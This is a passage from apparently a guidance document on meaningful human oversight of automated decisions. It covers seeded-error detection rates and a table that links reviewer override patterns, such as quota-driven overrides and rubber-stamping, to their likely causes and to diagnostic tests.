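*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European data protection guidelines that anticipate part of this problem. The guidelines say that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". An override made to fill a quota is hard to describe as more than that. A court or regulator could test for such overrides by asking for the reasons in a sample of cases and checking whether the overrides were right more often than random reversals would have been, and Team B would fail that test.

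The share of seeded errors that officers catch is a better number for managers to track than the override rate, as long as they report the false-override rate beside it. The EDPS checklist lists the error detection rate as a possible performance indicator. This rate too will become less reliable if bonuses depend on it, because officers will start looking for the seeded errors. It is safest to keep the results out of individual appraisals and use them to decide which screens, rules and workloads to change.

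### From a pattern to the next test

The table lists patterns a risk team might find in its records. Most have more than one possible cause. The last column gives the test most likely to distinguish between the causes, or to confirm the cause if only one is listed.

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides; staff catch most seeded errors and rarely reverse right advice | Correct use of a good system, or seeded errors that are too easy | Plant subtler errors copied from real failures |
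| Few overrides; most seeded errors get through | Signing without judging, or too little information to judge | Ask for first decisions on a random 5% of files |
| Few overrides; staff privately say the advice is often wrong | Workload, fear of blame, or disapproving managers | Compare offices, then interview staff about their last disagreement |
| One office never overrides | A local instruction, or an unusual caseload | Give that office and another the same sample of files |
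| Many overrides, spread evenly over easy and hard cases | Habit, guesswork, or distrust of the whole system | Check a random sample of overrides against the documents |
| Overrides rise at the end of each month | A target | Drop the target for one team and compare |
| Staff accept in less time than it takes to read the file | Rubber-stamping, or cases simple enough to judge at a glance | Compare times on clear, borderline and seeded cases |
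| Scores bunch just above the cut-off | Staff changing the inputs | Compare edits with documents, and count edits in each direction |
| Decisions stay the same when the system is off | Staff ignore it, or have learned its rules | Add cases that the system and the old rules treat differently |
| Staff switch to the system's answer whether or not their own was right | Automation bias, or doubt about their authority | Show them past cases where they were right, then repeat the test |
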